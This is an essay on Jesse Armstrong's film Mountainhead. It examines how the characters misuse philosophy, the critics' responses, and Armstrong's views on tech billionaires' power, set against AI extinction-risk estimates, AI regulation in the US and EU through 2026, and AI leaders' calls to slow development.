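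Randall declares his devotion to Kant, who held that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, and that we must never treat a person merely as a means to our ends. Killing Jeff to speed up an invention is clearly something Kant ruled out. When Venis replies by praising utilitarianism, Randall agrees even more strongly, apparently without noticing that the theories conflict.

The arguments in the scene fit Armstrong's description to The Ringer, "logical propositions taken to their illogical, extreme expressions", better than the slightly different one he gave IndieWire. His characters want something and accept any argument that leads to it, rather than following a sound argument to a terrible end. Prospect's *No Succession* (2025) traces the plot to Randall's hope of surviving as an upload.

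The comparison with DOGE is fair as an account of how people can reason about others they never see, but less fair as a comparison of deeds. Armstrong doesn't suggest that Musk wanted children to die. An official who stops a drug programme may never meet a patient, whereas Venis, Randall and Souper have to kill a man they have just had dinner with, and they are very bad at it. Armstrong told Hypebeast that the scene in which they agree to do it was a "technical challenge", because viewers had to believe from the start that someone could persuade friends or colleagues to do such a thing.

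### Does the film take its ideas seriously?

Several critics think the film mentions philosophies without examining them. Their main example is effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried supported that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. In Review Online complains that Armstrong never seriously scrutinizes it, and that Bankman-Fried hardly appears in a film that began with a book about him. Kalder says the characters justify themselves in "the gibberish language of tech ideology", and includes effective altruism in that language.

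Armstrong more or less accepts the description but not the complaint. He told Hypebeast that he wasn't drawn to the details of Hegel or Stoicism. For these men, he said, famous philosophers are "another set of brand names to be surrounded by". Someone who believes he is reasoning from first principles, "irrespective of what they want", enjoys having a great thinker on his side. Such men would have no reason to examine effective altruism carefully, because they use philosophy much as Souper uses his house.

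Armstrong also had a reason for letting the characters speak freely without correcting them. A year after the film came out, he told Broadcast that audiences recoil when they can feel a writer's "hand on the scales", and that if the point of view is too strong, the result is like a party political broadcast. A character who stopped the murder debate to explain what utilitarians really believe would have had that effect.

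This is a good defence of the murder scene, which is about the misuse of ideas, but it works less well for the film as a whole. A viewer who knows effective altruism only from *Mountainhead* could easily think it recommends killing people, and wouldn't learn why sincere, intelligent people find it persuasive. Armstrong seems to have been curious about that. When The Ringer's writer mentioned that she had covered Bankman-Fried's trial, Armstrong asked whether part of Bankman-Fried had been "for real" about effective altruism. She thought so, because Bankman-Fried's old blog showed him gradually becoming interested in utilitarianism. None of the four men in the film came to his beliefs that way, and a character who had might have been more frightening than Randall.

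Kalder's larger objection is that Armstrong has made the men ordinary. They are greedy, insecure and quarrelsome, much like the flatmates in *Peep Show*, and Kalder finds this reassuring but probably false. He argues that real tech billionaires are far stranger, citing Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist and the effigies of badly behaved AI that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, burned at company meetings. He adds that they have won so much for so long that their personalities may have changed in ways other people can't easily grasp.

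Armstrong had already decided who would be speaking, so letting the characters speak for themselves doesn't answer this. He made them a father, a dynamo, a usurper and a hanger-on, and four men in those roles will fight about rank whatever else they believe. Prospect makes the related point that the billionaires' staff barely appear, and that nobody in the house sees the four clearly from outside, as a junior employee might have done.

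Kalder is less convincing when he suggests that Armstrong has turned winners into losers. The men are foolish, but they still win. By the end Venis has his filter, Souper has his billion, and nobody has faced any consequences for the deaths.

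## What worries him about AI, wealth and political power

Armstrong has been reluctant to present the film as a warning. He told Chow that he tries to keep himself out of the story and hadn't meant to paint a wholly negative picture of tech leaders or AI, though his sense of what the technology "does and could do" obviously affected the film. "Maybe I do have some anxieties," he said. He was less guarded with Spencer. He told her he had put some of his anxieties into the film and hoped that people "feeling wonky about the world" could put theirs there too. The BBC reported that at the Hay Festival he called the writing cathartic.

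### The risk of extinction

Armstrong relied on what AI developers say when he discussed the technology's dangers with Chow. He imagined someone who knows the technology better than anyone and sees a one-in-five chance that it will wipe out humanity. He said such people are "some of the optimists", which he found "legitimately quite unnerving".

He didn't name anyone, and several prominent people had given similar figures by then. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of ending humanity within three decades. Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20% on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. In September 2025, after the film came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

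These figures are personal judgments, since there are no past cases to count. Most AI researchers give lower ones. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who says one in five is therefore fairly pessimistic for the field. Armstrong may have meant that such people are optimists about what AI can do for the world, which is true of Musk and Amodei. His point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be unnerving.

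*Mountainhead* is about a different danger, since people do all the killing and no AI escapes human control. Armstrong's remark to Variety at the premiere, which LXE ShowBiz reproduces, fits the film better than any percentage. "We just don't know," he said, adding that the film was about that moment of not knowing, which can be scary and sometimes funny.

### Trust and isolation

In the NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, Armstrong said tech leaders are asking for an enormous amount of trust because they know more about their technology than the public does. He said everyone else has "nothing to do other than hope" that these leaders have humanity's interests in mind, at least to some degree.

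He also gave a reason to doubt that they do. On yachts, in private jets and in gated communities, he said, you are "physically removed from your fellow human beings", and he thinks this has a psychological effect. He told Spencer, more mildly, that such a life doesn't help anyone understand how most people live. He offered no evidence beyond his own impressions, some from looking for a house to film in. In a BBC Radio 5 Live interview, reported in RTÉ's *Succession creator says his new film is 'not an Elon Musk hit'*, he said that rich people seem to live in "rooms that look like hotels" and that the places he scouted were surprisingly alike.

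The idea is plausible, but isolation doesn't fully explain how the men in the film behave. They know about the killing because they follow it on their phones all day. Randall even says, "That's why I'm so excited about these atrocities!" The violence can't hurt them, and nobody can make them answer for it. Cory Michael Smith, who plays Venis, gave a similar explanation when he told Hypebeast that no one can really reprimand the richest man in the world, because no one has any power over him. If Smith is right, a billionaire would be almost as dangerous if he were less isolated and took the bus instead of a private jet.

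### Sympathy for AI developers

In the magazine interview that celebsover50 reproduced, Armstrong expressed sympathy for the people building AI. He thinks their sense of responsibility is real, but that money strains it and regulation is too slow to help. The Guardian's *‘I have a lot of sympathy for Elon Musk’* (2025) takes its headline from his remark about the man most viewers thought he was attacking. According to RTÉ, he had already told Radio 5 Live that the film was not a "hit job" on Musk.

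This partly reflects how he works. He told Broadcast that his approach depends on "not looking down on my characters". But his explanation also affects what should be done about AI. Putting more careful people in charge of the companies could help if the trouble were reckless leaders. But if the trouble is money and competition, the new leaders would come under the same pressure, and a rule that binds every company would probably do more good.

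Armstrong hasn't drawn that conclusion in public, and he proposes no policy. That is sensible for a dramatist, but it leaves his complaint that regulation is slow rather vague. He doesn't say what regulation should require, who should enforce it or whether AI development itself should slow down. He joked to Broadcast that he might not "lay down the law about Trump or UFC or Anthropic". He would be pleased if one of his shows changed someone's attitudes, but he doesn't expect it.

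### Power more than wealth

At Hay, Armstrong said it was fair to ask why he was "doing these rich people again". He said he is interested in power, and that the question in *Succession* was "why is the world like it is, who has power?", according to the BBC. On Radio 5 Live, he said *Succession* was about newspapers and television news, while *Mountainhead* is about the power of tech, social media and AI, according to RTÉ. He considered setting both stories in the same fictional world but decided that their tones were too different, according to Soap Central's *Mountainhead almost served as a spin-off film to HBO’s Succession*, which draws on a TV Guide interview.

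Armstrong has called the power of the Roy family in *Succession* quaint compared with that of tech. He has a good case on reach. A news channel has a limited audience and its staff choose what to show, while Venis's platform, Traam, lets four billion people broadcast to each other without Venis having to choose anything. But the Roys use their channel to declare the winner of a disputed presidential election, to their own advantage, while Venis only talks about taking over the United States.

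Armstrong sees limits to what tech leaders can do. He told Michelle Goldberg, in the column on Portside, that much of society and government is "not amenable to a tech approach", and that DOGE "may have discovered that". He added that anyone who deals with systems involving a lot of real human beings may have discovered it too.

Events since then have mostly supported him. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending, and DOGE never came close. In November 2025 the head of the federal government's personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. This makes the coups in the film look less likely, but people who can't run a government can still do a lot of harm to it and to those who rely on it. The cuts to HIV drugs, for instance, required no understanding of how the aid system worked.

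### Musk, Washington and the states

Goldberg argued on Portside that tech billionaires still had an "ungodly amount of political power" even though Musk had stepped back from the White House. She noted that SpaceX was a front-runner to build part of Trump's Golden Dome missile shield and that tech executives had just gone with the president to Saudi Arabia.

Musk's own time in government was short, ending on 30 May 2025, the day before HBO showed the film. Within a week, he and Trump were insulting each other in public. In *Mountainhead*, the richest man in the world treats the president as an idiot he might replace. Musk's quarrel with Trump suggests that a president has many ways to hurt a billionaire whose companies depend on federal contracts.

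Goldberg also pointed out that the budget bill the House of Representatives had just passed would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause on 1 July 2025. California then passed a law in September that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December. The clause would probably have blocked both. Trump has kept trying to stop states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court.

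Around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Elon Musk welcomed the idea of AI regulation, saying that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). Eighteen months later he was working for a president whose party was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. This is a reason not to put much weight on what a tech leader says about regulation until he backs a particular law, though it doesn't show that Musk was insincere in 2023.

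### Trump and the next owner of HBO

Armstrong was blunter about Trump in June 2026 than he had been when the film came out. "I don't like Trump," he told Broadcast. He said that people in a democracy have to accept election results, and that this is "a red line" for him.

By then Paramount, run by David Ellison, had agreed to buy HBO's owner, Warner Bros. Discovery, for $110 billion, though the deal had not closed when Armstrong spoke. The old media power he called quaint is evidently still worth buying. Ellison's father, Larry, founded the software company Oracle and supports Trump. If the deal goes through, a family with a tech fortune will own the channel that made both *Succession* and *Mountainhead*.

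Armstrong told Broadcast that the takeover wouldn't affect what he pitched. He thought the people he pitches to at HBO wouldn't accept interference, and if they did, he wouldn't want to be with them. Asked whether moguls and tech owners might discourage shows like *Succession*, he said he didn't know, because people influence "their dominions in different ways". He thought they would be unwise to try, since writers would go elsewhere.

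His answer is convincing about his own position. He has an overall deal with HBO, a long list of awards and other networks that would be glad to have him. A less famous writer may have nowhere else to go, particularly when two large buyers of scripts merge. Owners can also influence programmes without ordering script changes, because an executive who expects trouble can turn down a pitch without outsiders knowing why.

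Goldberg had asked him a similar question a year earlier, about whether *Mountainhead* had made HBO nervous. He said on Portside that the network had been supportive and that, if it had any qualms, "I've never felt the vibrations myself". That counts in HBO's favour, but the network had different owners then.

### Is hope all the public has?

The public had some legal protection as well as hope when Armstrong spoke to NPR. On 19 May 2025, less than two weeks before the broadcast, Trump signed the Take It Down Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

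The European Union has since gone further by banning some of the tools. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Laws like these weaken the idea that governments can only watch, because they target a product as well as the people who misuse it. But the amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That delay supports Armstrong's complaint that regulation is slow.

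Neither law would have done much about the disaster in the film. Both could apply to sexual fakes, which might include some of Traam's fake rape videos, but not to a fake of a neighbour desecrating a temple, which contains no nudity. In *Mountainhead*, that sort of video helps start the killing. Forty-eight hours would also be far too long, since the film's governments begin to fall within a day.

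*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three large proposals by members of the US Congress on the most advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make the companies liable for some harms their models cause. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

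Armstrong overstated the public's helplessness, but less for the United States than for Europe. American voters can elect people who promise these laws, and some states have already acted. But until Congress passes a law, no federal regulator can stop a company from releasing a model solely because it is too dangerous. Americans therefore still depend heavily on the judgment of the people who make the most powerful systems.

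### AI leaders who want to slow down

Armstrong told Chow that the film mostly reflects fears that AI leaders have voiced themselves. By 2025, the heads of companies that specialised in AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had warned that it might cause human extinction, while most chief executives of the largest tech firms played the danger down. Altman had also begun to sound less worried as OpenAI grew. When California considered a strict AI safety bill in 2024, much of the industry opposed it.

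The claim is much easier to defend now. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei, who does not want a general pause, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law let the government block risky training, require outside testing of the models, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

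At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

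In the film, Jeff's friends treat his view of government safeguards as a betrayal. The heads of several leading AI companies now publicly hold a similar view. Armstrong was right to be afraid, but he didn't foresee how many of these men would ask for rules.

Not everyone believes them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and one of the few people Armstrong has named as a source for his characters, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That can happen, especially if only a large company can afford to comply. But a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer, so Sacks's objection is a better reason to examine the details than to have no rules. The public can also support outside tests without deciding whether Amodei or Altman is sincere, because the testers would check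 the models rather than rely on the companies' claims.
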